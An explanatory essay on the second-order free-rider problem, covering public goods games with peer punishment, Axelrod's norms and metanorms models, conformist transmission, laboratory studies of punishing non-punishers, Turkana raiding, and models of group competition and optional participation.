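# The second-order free-rider problem: who bears the cost of punishing rule-breakers

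## Why punishing a rule-breaker is itself a public good

In the theory of collective action, the second-order free-rider problem concerns groups that live by a rule no central authority enforces, such as fishers who have agreed on a catch limit. When someone breaks the rule, somebody else has to give up time, money or goodwill to confront or penalize the offender. The whole group benefits when people keep following the rule, including members who didn't help punish. Each member is therefore better off if someone else does the punishing, but if they all wait for others to act, people stop following the rule.

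In the first-order free-rider problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes it, each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, and she probably loses more by contributing than she gains. A first-order free rider enjoys the shared benefit without contributing. A second-order free rider contributes or obeys the rule, but leaves others to punish rule-breakers.

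Economists call a good "public" when nobody can feasibly keep it from some members of a group once others have it. Street lighting is a common example, and deterrence is a less obvious one.

### The game with four players

The standard laboratory model is the public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to keep and how many to put in a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each contributed token therefore yields 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.6.

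If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If Ann, Ben and Carol contribute everything and Dan keeps his 20, each player receives 24 from the pot, so Dan ends with 44. Compared with full contribution, Dan gains 12 tokens and each of the others loses 8.

With peer punishment added, each individual can choose to pay to penalize a rule-breaker. The punisher pays 1 token for every 3 tokens the offender loses. (*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports the experiment that used these prices and the 20-token endowment; a Macmillan textbook figure, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, gives the set-up.) Wiping out Dan's gain of 12 takes 4 tokens, or slightly more to leave him strictly worse off. Suppose Ann pays the 4 tokens. Nobody receives the tokens Dan loses, so at this point Ann is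 down 4 and nobody has gained anything.

The return comes only if Dan changes his behavior. If he contributes in one round he would otherwise have sat out, each of the others gets 32 instead of 24. Ann nets 8 − 4 = 4, while Ben and Carol each gain 8 without paying anything.

The 4-token gap between Ann and the bystanders is a small example of the second-order problem, and it does not shrink over time. If Dan's reform lasts ten rounds, Ann's decision leaves her 76 tokens better off and Ben 80 tokens better off.

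Punishing differs from contributing, though, because it can leave the person who does it better off. Contributing 20 tokens leaves Ann 12 worse off in the round whatever the others do. Punishing Dan leaves her 4 better off once he has reformed for a single round, provided that nobody else would have punished him. She should therefore punish him only if she expects nobody else to, a situation theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. The temptation to free-ride is also smaller, since skipping the punishment saves her 4 tokens once, while skipping the contribution saves her 12 every round.

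*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) explains why withholding contributions is a poor response to Dan, since the cooperators who withdraw also lose the benefits of cooperation. If Ann, Ben and Carol all keep their tokens, they have 20 each, compared with 24 each when they contribute and Dan does not. A fine penalizes only Dan. The paper also describes what happens when more successful strategies spread. Cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do and gradually replace them. Once punishers are scarce, free riders can return.

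Penalties also use up resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that deterring free riders with penalties exchanges one free rider problem for another, more tolerable one, because the group now spends something on watching and punishing. In the game, Ann's fee and Dan's fine together destroy 16 tokens. Each round in which Dan contributes fully adds 12 to the group's total, so the group, including Dan, comes out ahead after two such rounds.

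### The game with forty players

David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that large groups find it harder to cooperate than small ones. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot reach such an agreement, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

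Punishing also becomes less worthwhile for the punisher in a larger group. With 40 players and the multiplier still at 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.04 to each player. Dan would get back only 0.8 from contributing his 20 tokens, so he gains 19.2 by withholding them. A fine of that size costs the punisher 6.4. If Dan then contributes, each other member gains 0.8 a round. If Ann punishes him alone, she recovers her cost after eight rounds and profits only from the ninth, while the 38 bystanders profit from the first.

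Yet punishing Dan is still a good deal for the others as a group. They gain 39 × 0.8 = 31.2 tokens in the first round alone, almost five times the fee. If all 39 split the fee evenly, each would pay about 0.16 of a token and get 0.8 back within a round. The problem is that one person pays the whole fee for a benefit that all 39 receive.

The general condition is short. Let $m$ be the return to each player from one contributed token, $r$ the fine that a fee of 1 buys, $x$ the number of tokens withheld, and $T$ the number of extra rounds of full contribution that the punishment brings about. The offender's gain is $(1-m)x$, so the fee needed to cancel it is $(1-m)x/r$. Every other member receives $mx$ for each round of reform. A lone punisher profits if

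$$T\,m\,x > \frac{(1-m)\,x}{r}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad T > \frac{1-m}{r\,m}.$$

The threshold does not depend on the amount withheld. With $r = 3$, it is half a round when $m = 0.4$ and eight rounds when $m = 0.04$. Fines that are harsher or cheaper to impose (a larger $r$) lower the threshold, but a bystander always remains better off than the punisher by exactly the fee.

If the players will never meet again, $T$ is zero for Ann and the condition cannot hold. Dan may well behave better afterwards, but only the strangers he plays with next will benefit, and Ann is 4 tokens poorer. Yet Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punish free riders heavily even when it is costly and brings the punisher no material benefit. This is evidence against the assumption that players care only about tokens, but it doesn't change how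 many tokens Ann loses or gains by punishing.

Ann has to guess $T$ in advance. $T$ also depends on Dan expecting another fine if he withholds again, so she may have to pay more than once. But if Dan believes the threat from the start, he never withholds and she never pays.

### From Olson to Heckathorn

The modern discussion starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest merely because they share it. They need what Olson called a selective incentive, which treats contributors differently from non-contributors. This can be a reward, such as discounted insurance for union members, or a punishment, such as threats by union members against strikebreakers.

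Olson looked at how a selective incentive affects the person who receives it but neglected the decision of the person who provides it. In 1970 the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer argued that if it is never rational to contribute to a public good, it cannot be rational to contribute to the incentives that produce one. They took this as grounds for dismissing selective incentives altogether.

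The sociologist Pamela Oliver gave the answer that later work builds on. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, agreed that using a selective incentive provides a public good and so invites free riding. But she denied that the two decisions must come out the same way, since their costs and returns differ. In simplified form, her condition is that using an incentive is rational when

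$$\sum_k G(k)\,P'_k \;-\; \sum_k G(k)\,P_k \;>\; U,$$

where $G(k)$ is what the user gains if $k$ people cooperate, $P_k$ is the probability that $k$ people cooperate without the incentive, $P'_k$ is the probability with it, and $U$ is the cost of using it. The left-hand side is just the improvement that the user can expect from other people's changed behavior. In the game with four players, Ann's improvement is 8 tokens a round and her cost is 4, so punishing can pay someone for whom contributing does not. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's dismissal was too quick. (With 40 players and only a few rounds left, it would be right in practice.)

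Oliver let the cost $U$ vary with the number of people who cooperate, which affects rewards and punishments differently because rewards go to those who cooperate and punishments to those who do not. If 38 people out of 40 keep a rule, rewarding obedience takes 38 rewards, while punishing disobedience takes two punishments. If the cost per person is equal, punishment costs less whenever more than half the group complies. It costs least when everyone complies, since the only cost is then that of making the threat. Strikes, traffic laws and immunization programs need nearly everyone's cooperation, and they tend to rely on penalties.

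The same reasoning predicts intermittent enforcement. Suppose a group gets the full benefit when 90% of its members comply, and somewhat more than 90% would comply without any threat of punishment. Punishing the last few violators then brings the punisher nothing, so enforcement lapses. More people notice and defect, which endangers the shared benefit and makes punishment worthwhile again. Oliver saw this cycle in law enforcement and in the immunization of schoolchildren.

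She also suggested that the people who provide incentives might themselves be given incentives. In workplace charity drives, organizers give business leaders luncheons and public thanks, and the leaders in turn pressure their employees to give. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied the problem in a laboratory experiment with a shared fund for penalties. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device*, wrote that "the provision of punishment is itself a public good", and added that the problem recurs at the next level, with those who fail to punish the non-punishers.

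In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, the sociologist Heckathorn (1989) found that second-order cooperation (enforcing a rule) is surprisingly robust relative to first-order cooperation (contributing). He concluded that hypocrisy, in which people enforce a rule they do not keep, may play a "crucial transitional role" in starting collective action and in sustaining it in bad times.

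The four-player game shows why this is less odd than it sounds. Start with everyone keeping their tokens. Ann can contribute, which costs her 12 on balance, or she can spend 4 on fining Ben. If Ben gives in, she collects 8 a round. A selfish Ann fines Ben and goes on keeping her own 20. But Ben has the same reason to lean on Carol, as Carol has to lean on Dan and Dan on Ann. Once each of them credibly threatens the next, all four contribute and each has 32 tokens where there used to be 20, although nobody set out to obey the rule. (Carol would still rather that Ann paid for disciplining Ben, so the second-order problem has not gone away. It is only smaller than the first-order one.)

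Oliver and Marwell (2001), in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, describe a similar process in Heckathorn's wider body of models. Members make others comply while defecting themselves, until there are enough sanctions to make everyone cooperate. Many of the model groups instead settle into a division of labor, in which some members cooperate and others take on the burden of enforcing cooperation. In Heckathorn's basic case, an outside agent punishes the whole group if anyone defects, but members may also sanction one another to organize resistance to that agent. The models have had at least one practical application, in an AIDS-prevention program that used peer pressure to discourage needle sharing.

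Korman and Vacus (2021), in *On the Role of Hypocrisy in Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons*, explicitly model hypocrisy as a stepping stone from defection to cooperation. They place players on a network and begin with 99% of them defecting. Their hypocrites differ slightly from Heckathorn's because they make a token contribution to look cooperative, but they too put pressure on their neighbors. In one example, cooperating costs 1 and pretending to cooperate costs 0.2, while each neighbor who is not a defector imposes a cost of 0.5 on a defector and 0.25 on a hypocrite. With one such neighbor, defecting costs 0.5 and hypocrisy costs 0.45, so the defector becomes a hypocrite. With four, hypocrisy costs 1.2, so cooperating costs less. When Korman and Vacus removed hypocrisy from the simulation, the population kept defecting.

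It also stayed stuck when the pressure on hypocrites was too strong, and this seems to me-too moralists an awkward result.

*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025) observes that people often condemn hypocrisy whether or not it does harm. In its model, a group that punished hypocrites as harshly as open defectors would remove the step by which defectors become cooperators. Real groups may differ from the model, whose players feel no resentment at taking orders from someone who breaks the same rule. Oliver thought anger at being punished was common enough to disrupt the cooperation that the punishment was meant to secure.

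### Five reasons a violation goes unpunished

Suppose that Dan withholds his tokens and nobody fines him. There are at least five possible explanations, which call for different remedies, so the missing fine doesn't by itself show that Ann, Ben and Carol are second-order free riders.

The three may also leave the cost to one another. They all saw what Dan did and want him fined, but each hopes that someone else will pay the 4 tokens. Only this case is second-order free riding in the strict sense. Price and colleagues define a first-order free rider as someone who benefits from a joint effort and does not do enough, although she could have helped without bearing a cost out of proportion to her share of the benefit. The same definition can be applied to punishment, and it excludes many bystanders.

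A rule-breaker may also go unpunished because nobody knows who should act. Ann, Ben and Carol would each gladly do it, but Ann thinks Ben is dealing with it and Ben thinks Carol is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates coordination problems, where people lack information, from collective action problems, where their interests conflict. This confusion is a coordination problem. A rota would solve it, but would do little if people were trying to leave the punishing to others.

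It is harder to say whether Ann is free riding if she stays quiet for fear of retaliation. If Dan can answer her fine with one of the same size, punishing him costs her 16 tokens instead of 4, and she needs more than two rounds of good behavior from him to profit. Price and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which people would lose more by joining a collective effort than they would gain from it. They suspect that members of fairly equal groups do not regard people who stay out for this reason as free riders, since joining would have meant being exploited. Ann has the same kind of excuse, at least if nobody offers to share the risk.

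Some people do not punish because they do not want to or do not think it is their job. Carol may believe that Dan had a good reason for breaking the rule, or that only officials should fine people. She is not a second-order free rider, because removing the fee for punishing would lead a free rider to punish Dan but would not change her decision.

Finally, a violation may go unpunished because nobody noticed it. Experimenters can show every player what the others contributed, but a fisher may exceed the catch limit at night without being seen. Someone who could not have known about a violation is not free riding by failing to punish it. But Oliver counts the cost of detecting violators as part of the cost of using a penalty, so if keeping watch is tiresome and each member leaves it to the rest, their ignorance is itself a result of second-order free riding.

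## Punishing those who fail to punish

If Ben and Carol leave Ann to pay for disciplining Dan, the most direct remedy is to fine Ben and Carol too. Theorists call this second-order punishment, and a norm that requires it a metanorm. A selfish bystander will punish Dan if the fine for letting him off is larger than the fee for punishing him.

But then someone has to fine the bystander. Suppose it is Ben's turn to spend the 4 tokens that cancel Dan's gain, and he keeps them. Carol could cancel Ben's saving by fining him 4 tokens, which would cost her about 1.33 because a fee of 1 buys a fine of 3. Carol would rather keep her 1.33. Ann could fine Carol that much for 0.44, but she would rather keep her tokens too. The same problem recurs at each further level, where the fee is two-thirds smaller but never zero. Models of metanorms give different results on whether temptations this small can still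 make a rule collapse. Experiments also leave it unclear whether people punish non-punishers at all.

### Axelrod's norms game and metanorms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built the best-known model in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Twenty simulated agents play what he called the norms game, in which every agent gets one chance to defect each round. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Before deciding, each agent learns $S$, the chance that any given other agent will see it defect, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, which takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the defector.

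Two traits, boldness and vengefulness, determine what an agent does. An agent defects whenever its boldness is greater than $S$, the chance of being seen, so an agent with a boldness of 3/7 defects if that chance is below about 43%. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a defection it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the starting values are random.

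After four rounds, the program adds up the points and produces a new generation, keeping the population at 20. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Six binary digits encode an agent's two traits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping whenever the program copies it, so new combinations keep appearing.

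The agents in this model don't reason, so vengefulness spreads only if vengeful agents outscore the others, and mostly they don't. An agent that punishes a lone defector loses 2 points while the defector loses 9, so it gains on the defector but falls 2 points behind every agent that didn't punish. If it punishes five defectors, it loses 10 points while each defector loses only 9, so it falls behind the defectors too. Vengefulness then declines and boldness rises. Axelrod ran the norms game five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) confirmed this in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. They rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

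The metanorms game adds a punishment for agents that see a defection and do nothing. Each of the 18 remaining agents has the same chance $S$ of seeing this failure to punish, and any agent that sees it can fine the non-punisher 9 points, losing 2 points itself. In all five of Axelrod's runs, again of 100 generations, the norm took hold. He wrote that the game "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

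Axelrod stopped the regress partly by having one number, vengefulness, govern both kinds of punishing. An agent that is 5/7 likely to punish defectors is therefore also 5/7 likely to punish non-punishers. No agent can do the first and skip the second, although skipping it would save points. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. Real people can do one without the other, for example by scolding a litterer but not the passers-by who kept quiet.

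### Why the norm collapses in longer runs

Even with the link in place, the good result turned out to be temporary. Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm was nearly always in force after 100 generations of the metanorms game, as Axelrod had reported, but that over a million generations it usually collapsed. The starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can carry the population from any state to any other. (Axelrod could hardly have discovered this, since the computing power that it took did not exist in 1986.)

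Even when everyone punishes every defection they see, a defector can still come out ahead if almost nobody is likely to notice. A defector gains 3 points while everyone else loses 1, which puts it 4 ahead. If each of the 19 others has a chance $S$ of seeing the defection, the defector expects to lose $19 \times 9 \times S = 171S$ points to punishment, and each of the others expects to lose $2S$ by punishing it. Punishment therefore reduces the lead by $169S$, which more than cancels it once $S$ exceeds about 2.4%.

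An agent that notices a defection loses 2 points by punishing it. If the agent ignores it, each of 18 others has a chance $S$ of catching the lapse and fining the agent 9 points, so the expected loss is $162S$. This is less than 2 points whenever $S$ is below about 1.2%. If boldness drifts a little lower than usual, most of the remaining defections are safe to ignore. Agents that ignore them do better, so vengefulness falls, which makes ignoring the next defection safer still, and eventually boldness becomes advantageous again.

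A population in which nobody breaks the rule has a purer form of the same trouble, because nobody can be seen failing to punish. An agent that would punish every defection and an agent that would punish none earn exactly the same score. Their numbers then drift at random, and non-punishers can become common without anything in the group's behavior changing. When a mutation finally produces a defector, there may be too few punishers left to stop it. (A shared fund for penalties is less exposed to this, since a missed payment shows up whether or not anyone has broken the rule.)

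This explains why, surprisingly, the norm held in almost every run when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10. With more to gain, agents risk defections that others are more likely to see, up to an $S$ of about 6.5% when everyone punishes. Failures to punish are then easier to see as well, so agents can punish more of them under the metanorm. A rule that people are constantly tempted to break may therefore be easier to enforce than one they rarely test.

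Other changes to the model weakened Axelrod's conclusion. His agents can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but the others can fine an agent up to 171 points for that defection and up to 3,078 for failures to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the fee and the fine for second-order punishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. They consider the smaller amounts more realistic, and quote Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at the colleagues who failed to complain. The norm also collapsed sooner when mutations were a tenth as frequent, and when the program chose which agent to copy by picking two at random and taking the higher scorer.

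Metanorms still kept the norm going for hundreds of generations longer than it would otherwise have lasted. But Axelrod's five runs are poor evidence that a metanorm can sustain a rule indefinitely, and the setting favored the norm's survival.

### Stable, whatever the rule

In 1992 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson analyzed the problem algebraically in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They studied a strategy they called moralistic, whose followers cooperate and punish both people who don't cooperate and people who fail to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, the strategy is stable once it is common, because defectors do worse than moralists, and so do people who cooperate but don't punish.

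The "anything else" in the title refers to the fact that the same threats can hold any behavior in place, including one that benefits nobody. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan follow a rule that each must burn 5 tokens a round. Anyone who refuses, or who skips a fine they were supposed to impose, can expect each of the others to spend 2 tokens to fine them 6. If Dan refuses, he saves 5 tokens and loses 18. If Ann doesn't fine him, she saves 2 and loses 12 in fines from Ben and Carol. So all four keep burning tokens, and as long as they all obey, nobody has to spend any on imposing fines.

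Metanorms work the same way whether or not the rule does any good. When a rule produces a shared benefit, people who break it enjoy that benefit as much as people who keep it, so the only differences between them are the burden of obeying and the fine for disobeying. Metanorms can therefore help explain why a group keeps a rule, but not why so many of the rules that groups keep are useful.

The moralistic strategy's answer to the regress is also suspect. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, group it with models in which people punish non-punishers, then those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. They grant that the logic holds but say "it seems like a mathematical trick". They also object to two other common solutions. Leaving punishment to a state does not explain how people managed before there were states, and assuming that punishment is free ignores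 the fact that harming someone always costs at least a little.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd offered a way to stop after a finite number of levels. Their people do not calculate. They learn how to behave by copying others, and they have two habits in doing so: they copy whoever is doing well, and they copy whatever most people do. If $p$ is the share of people who have a trait, such as punishing defectors, the share changes by

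$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\Delta b + \alpha\,(2p-1)\big].$$

Here $\Delta b$ is how much better off people with the trait are than people without it, and $\beta$ rescales that difference to lie between −1 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ is how strongly people tend to copy the majority. The last term is positive whenever more than half the group has the trait. A trait that leaves people worse off, making $\Delta b$ negative, can therefore survive if it is common and the disadvantage is small compared with the effect of copying the majority.

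Without punishment, conformity can sustain contributions to a public good only if $\alpha$ is above one half, because contributing lowers a person's payoff so much. A population that conformist would never adopt anything new. Punishment needs less conformity to sustain it. Where nearly everyone contributes and fines make defection unprofitable, people defect only by mistake, so a punisher seldom has to fine anyone. Punishing a non-punisher is needed even less often, since one person must first fail to contribute by mistake and another must then mistakenly fail to fine them.

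Each level's cost disadvantage is roughly $N \times e$ times that of the level below, where $N$ is the size of the group and $e$ the rate of mistakes. In a group of ten with a 5% error rate, each disadvantage is about half the last, because any member can make the mistake. An error rate of 0.5% would reduce each to about a twentieth of the last. The table shows the disadvantage at each level for ten people with a 5% error rate, when punishers pay 1 token to impose a fine of 3.

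| Whom the punisher fines | Punisher's disadvantage per round, in tokens | Weight on copying the majority needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not contribute | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| People who did not fine non-contributors | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| People who did not fine those non-punishers | 0.125 | 0.4% |
| The next level up | 0.06 | 0.2% |

By the tenth level, the punishers' disadvantage is a thousandth of a token. It is never zero, so if people copied only the successful, punishers would always disappear eventually. But any tendency to copy the majority, however weak, outweighs the disadvantage at some level. Once punishing is stable at that level, people do better by punishing at the level below, because those who don't are fined. The same then happens at each lower level, normally until people also do better by contributing.

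The argument holds only if mistakes are rarer than one in $N$. In the game with forty players, the error rate must be below 2.5%, which would be hard to achieve.

Conformity can also make up for fines that are too small to deter anyone on their own. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than their chances of being penalized would warrant, and why people wait in line. If anything, copying the majority adds to Boyd and Richerson's worry about harmful rules, since it protects whatever is common. A group in which nobody contributes and nobody punishes is stable too. Henrich and Boyd answer that groups compete. A group with a useful norm produces more, so it may outgrow its neighbors or defeat them in war, or the neighbors may copy its better-off members.

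The model assumes that people can find out how the majority treats non-punishers, which they must do to copy it. In a group of ten with a 5% error rate, somebody fails to contribute in about 40% of rounds. An occasion to fine a non-punisher arises in about 16% of rounds, an occasion for the third row of the table in about 6%, and one for the fifth level in 1%. People therefore have the least to copy at the higher levels, where Henrich and Boyd's model relies on conformity. This milder form of the visibility problem would matter less if people picked up the norm from talk, since a group can condemn shirkers in gossip and stories without waiting for one to appear.

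### Second-order punishment in the laboratory

A standard public goods game with punishment ends each round after one set of fines. To study second-order punishment, experimenters add a stage in which players can respond to how others have punished. But players can use this stage in several ways. Ben can fine Carol for letting Dan off, but he can also fine Ann for punishing someone who didn't deserve it, or because she punished him.

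Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, added a second punishment stage mainly to restrain misdirected punishment. In an earlier experiment by Page, Putterman and Olivier Bochet, some fines had fallen on high contributors. Groups of four played ten rounds in that experiment, with 10 experimental dollars each per round. A single punishment stage raised the average contribution from 4.75 to 6.93, but average earnings slipped from 12.85 to 12.52 (not a statistically significant difference) because fees and fines used up 1.64 per player per round.

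When players could punish punishment, direct retaliation declined and efficiency improved, but some retaliation moved into the new stage. Cinyabuguma and colleagues call the extra stage a partial solution, and in their 2006 published version the gains in contributions and earnings were slight and not statistically significant. The experiment gives more evidence on whether fear of a second fine restrains unfair punishers than on whether it gets bystanders to act.

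Laurent Denant-Boemont, David Masclet and Charles Noussair (2007) studied the punishment of bystanders more directly in *Punishment, Counterpunishment and Sanction Enforcement in a Social Dilemma Experiment*. They varied whether players could avenge fines and whether they could fine others for how those others had treated third parties. Players did punish people who had failed to sanction a third party, which raised contributions, but they also took revenge, which lowered contributions by more. With five rounds of unrestricted fining after each contribution decision, contributions were lower than with one round, and players ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished. Adding levels of punishment did harm here, although it helps in Henrich and Boyd's model, which does not include revenge.

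Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay (2008) found still less support for metanorms. In three experiments, participants played a cooperative game and could then reward or punish one another, both for how they had played and for how they had used rewards and punishments. Participants rewarded those who had rewarded cooperators, or punished those who had given no rewards. But they neither rewarded people who had punished free riders nor punished people who hadn't, and they did not approve of punishers more than of non-punishers.

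The approval result is the most informative because approving of someone costs nothing. If participants had thought that punishing free riders was a duty and had only been unwilling to pay for it, they should at least have thought better of the people who did it.

### The Turkana

The Turkana of Kenya are nomadic herders, about half a million people with no central authority, who raid neighboring peoples for cattle. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011), in *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare*, studied a representative sample of 88 recent raids. Raiding parties had several hundred men, most of whom were neither kin nor daily companions. Each warrior ran a substantial risk of being killed, while others shared the benefits of the fighting, so the temptation to hang back was strong.

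Some men deserted or behaved like cowards, and the community punished them with fines and collective beatings. This is first-order punishment, but it makes the second-order problem acute, because someone has to help beat a neighbor who may resent it for years.

Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, asked why people take part in punishment. She used vignette experiments, in which subjects judge the people in an invented case. Her Turkana subjects expressed punitive feelings toward second-order free riders and toward people who sanctioned irresponsibly. Mathew cautiously concludes that norms like these are a possible way in which punishment by ordinary people could have evolved.

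Saying that a shirker deserves punishment is much easier than punishing him, and the Turkana's judgments about hypothetical cases do not show how often they act on them. But the ease of expressing a judgment can't fully explain why the Turkana differ from laboratory players, because Kiyonari and Barclay's participants withheld even their approval.

More likely, the Turkana share an understanding of what a bystander owes the group, which laboratory players lack. Strangers who meet for an hour or two have no agreed rule about who should punish, so a player who leaves a free rider alone has broken no promise, and others may see a player who does punish as merely aggressive. A Turkana man who stays away when his community disciplines a deserter has failed to do what people expect of him. The stakes are also higher in a raid, where a lapse can get others killed, than in the laboratory, where it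 loses them a little money. And the Turkana go on living with one another, so a reputation for shirking lasts. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Disapproval of people who punish without good cause may matter just as much as disapproval of those who fail to punish. In Denant-Boemont and colleagues' game, the extra rounds that let players punish those who had failed to punish also let them pursue grudges, and the grudges did more harm than the enforcement did good. A metanorm against both punishing too little and punishing without good cause gives a man who joins in a justified beating some protection against the accusation that he is settling a private score.

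## How punishers can survive without punishing non-punishers

In Henrich and Boyd's model, people's tendency to copy the majority outweighs the small disadvantage that punishers suffer when violations are rare. Other theorists have proposed that competition between groups or the freedom to stay out of the joint project can offset this disadvantage. Some have looked for sanctions that don't disadvantage the punisher, so that no one gains by leaving the punishing to others.

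### Competition between groups

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson simulated competition between groups in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). Their model has 128 groups with three types of member. Defectors give nothing, plain contributors give but never punish, and punishers give and punish. Shin, Vallury and colleagues rebuilt the model with the same default values in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022). In the table, $x$ is the share of the group that contributes and $y$ is the share that punishes.

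| Type | Payoff per period |
|---|---|
| Plain contributor | $1 + 0.5x - 0.2$ |
| Defector | $1 + 0.5x - 0.8y$ |
| Punisher | $1 + 0.5x - 0.2 - 0.2(1-x)$ |

Contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.2 however many others contribute, but punishing lowers it less as defectors become scarce. People who mean to contribute fail by mistake 2% of the time. In a group without deliberate defectors, punishing therefore lowers a person's payoff by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, a fiftieth of the reduction from contributing.

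Members meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is better off, especially when the gap is wide. In a mostly cooperative group without punishment, a contributor who meets a defector switches to defecting about 53.6% of the time, whereas a punisher who meets a plain contributor stops punishing about 50.08% of the time. Punishers therefore decline very slowly, and a weak force in their favor can sustain them.

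Contests between groups supply that force. In each period, every group has a 1.5% chance of entering a contest with another, and the winner takes over the loser. A fully cooperative group always beats one in which nobody contributes, while two equally cooperative groups have even chances. Punishers help a group win only indirectly, by deterring defection. Once they make up less than a quarter of the members, a defector loses less in fines than the 0.2 he saves by not contributing, so defection spreads and the group is likely to lose its next contest.

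Each run starts with one group of punishers and 127 groups of defectors and covers 2,000 simulated years, one per period. Boyd and colleagues found that competition alone sustained cooperation only in small groups, but that adding punishment sustained it in large groups too. Shin and colleagues' version covers groups of 20 to 120 members.

This works only if the groups stay different from one another, and in the model only 1% of the encounters in which people copy each other are with outsiders. The model also makes punishing less of a burden in large groups. A punisher loses the full 0.2 only if practically everyone else defects, so she loses just 0.002 when one person in a group of 100 defects. In effect the punishers share the burden, which Ann, Ben and Carol fail to do. If each punisher lost 0.2 for every defector, two mistakes a round in a group of 100 would take 0.4 from her, twice what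 she loses by contributing. Some burdens of enforcement also stay the same when offenders are rare, since a fisher who patrols at night loses the same sleep whether or not he catches anyone.

In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found that experimental subjects were more willing to punish defectors, but not cooperators, when groups competed. This fits the theory, though it is only weak evidence of how the willingness to punish arose. Rivalry between groups may not favor cooperation if defectors can punish too, a possibility most earlier models excluded. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) examined it in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* and found that punishment can then promote defection.

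### Freedom to stay out

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, used a model without competing groups. In their main example, five people at a time, drawn from a population of 100, can join a project or decline. Those who decline, called loners, take a safe income of 1. Each participant either contributes 1 or defects by contributing nothing, and the participants share three times the total equally. Punishers contribute and then pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1. Each participant nets 2 if all five contribute and nothing if all five defect.

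Loners can displace defectors. When everyone defects, staying out earns 1 and joining earns 0, so loners spread. Once most people stay out, projects are very small. With two participants, each contributed token returns 1.5 to its contributor, so contributing is profitable whatever the other person does. Contributors and punishers then spread, and projects grow again until a contributed token returns only 0.6 to its contributor.

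If plain contributors spread, they have no defense against defectors, who take over and restart the cycle. If punishers spread, a defector does badly. With four punishers in the project, he collects 2.4 from the pot and loses 4 in fines, ending with -1.6, while each punisher ends with 1.1.

Second-order free riders can still undermine punishment. As in Axelrod's metanorms game, non-punishers can spread by chance while nobody breaks the rule, and a single plain contributor has a 1% chance of its strategy taking over. Defectors can then return. The option to stay out doesn't prevent this collapse, but it lets the population recover. When random changes of strategy are rare, punishers dominate 72% of the time, plain contributors 14%, loners 9% and defectors 5%. In the compulsory version of the game, defectors dominate almost all the time. Punishment never gets started there because a lone punisher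 among four defectors ends with −1.6, while each defector ends with −0.4.

Hauert and colleagues also let punishers fine plain contributors for failing to punish, and this hardly changed the result. Contributors, defectors and punishers are seldom all present at once, so punishers rarely see a contributor fail to punish a defector. Fining loners as heavily as defectors reduced the punishers' share of the time from 72% to 40%, because it made it harder for the population to move away from defection.

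In the model, only contributors can punish, and they can punish only defectors. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed both restrictions. Contributors, defectors and loners could each punish any combination of the three, which gives 24 strategies instead of four. Across 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs, cooperation averaged 34% without punishment, 87% with the original four strategies, and 34% with all 24.

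Punishment now protects whichever strategy is already common. Loners who punish contributors keep them from spreading, and defectors who punish loners keep loners from replacing them, which blocks an earlier step in the escape from defection. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishing is mostly a self-interested way of suppressing rivals. This objection is serious, but it applies only if people who stay out of a project seek out and punish those who joined, or are open to punishment by them.

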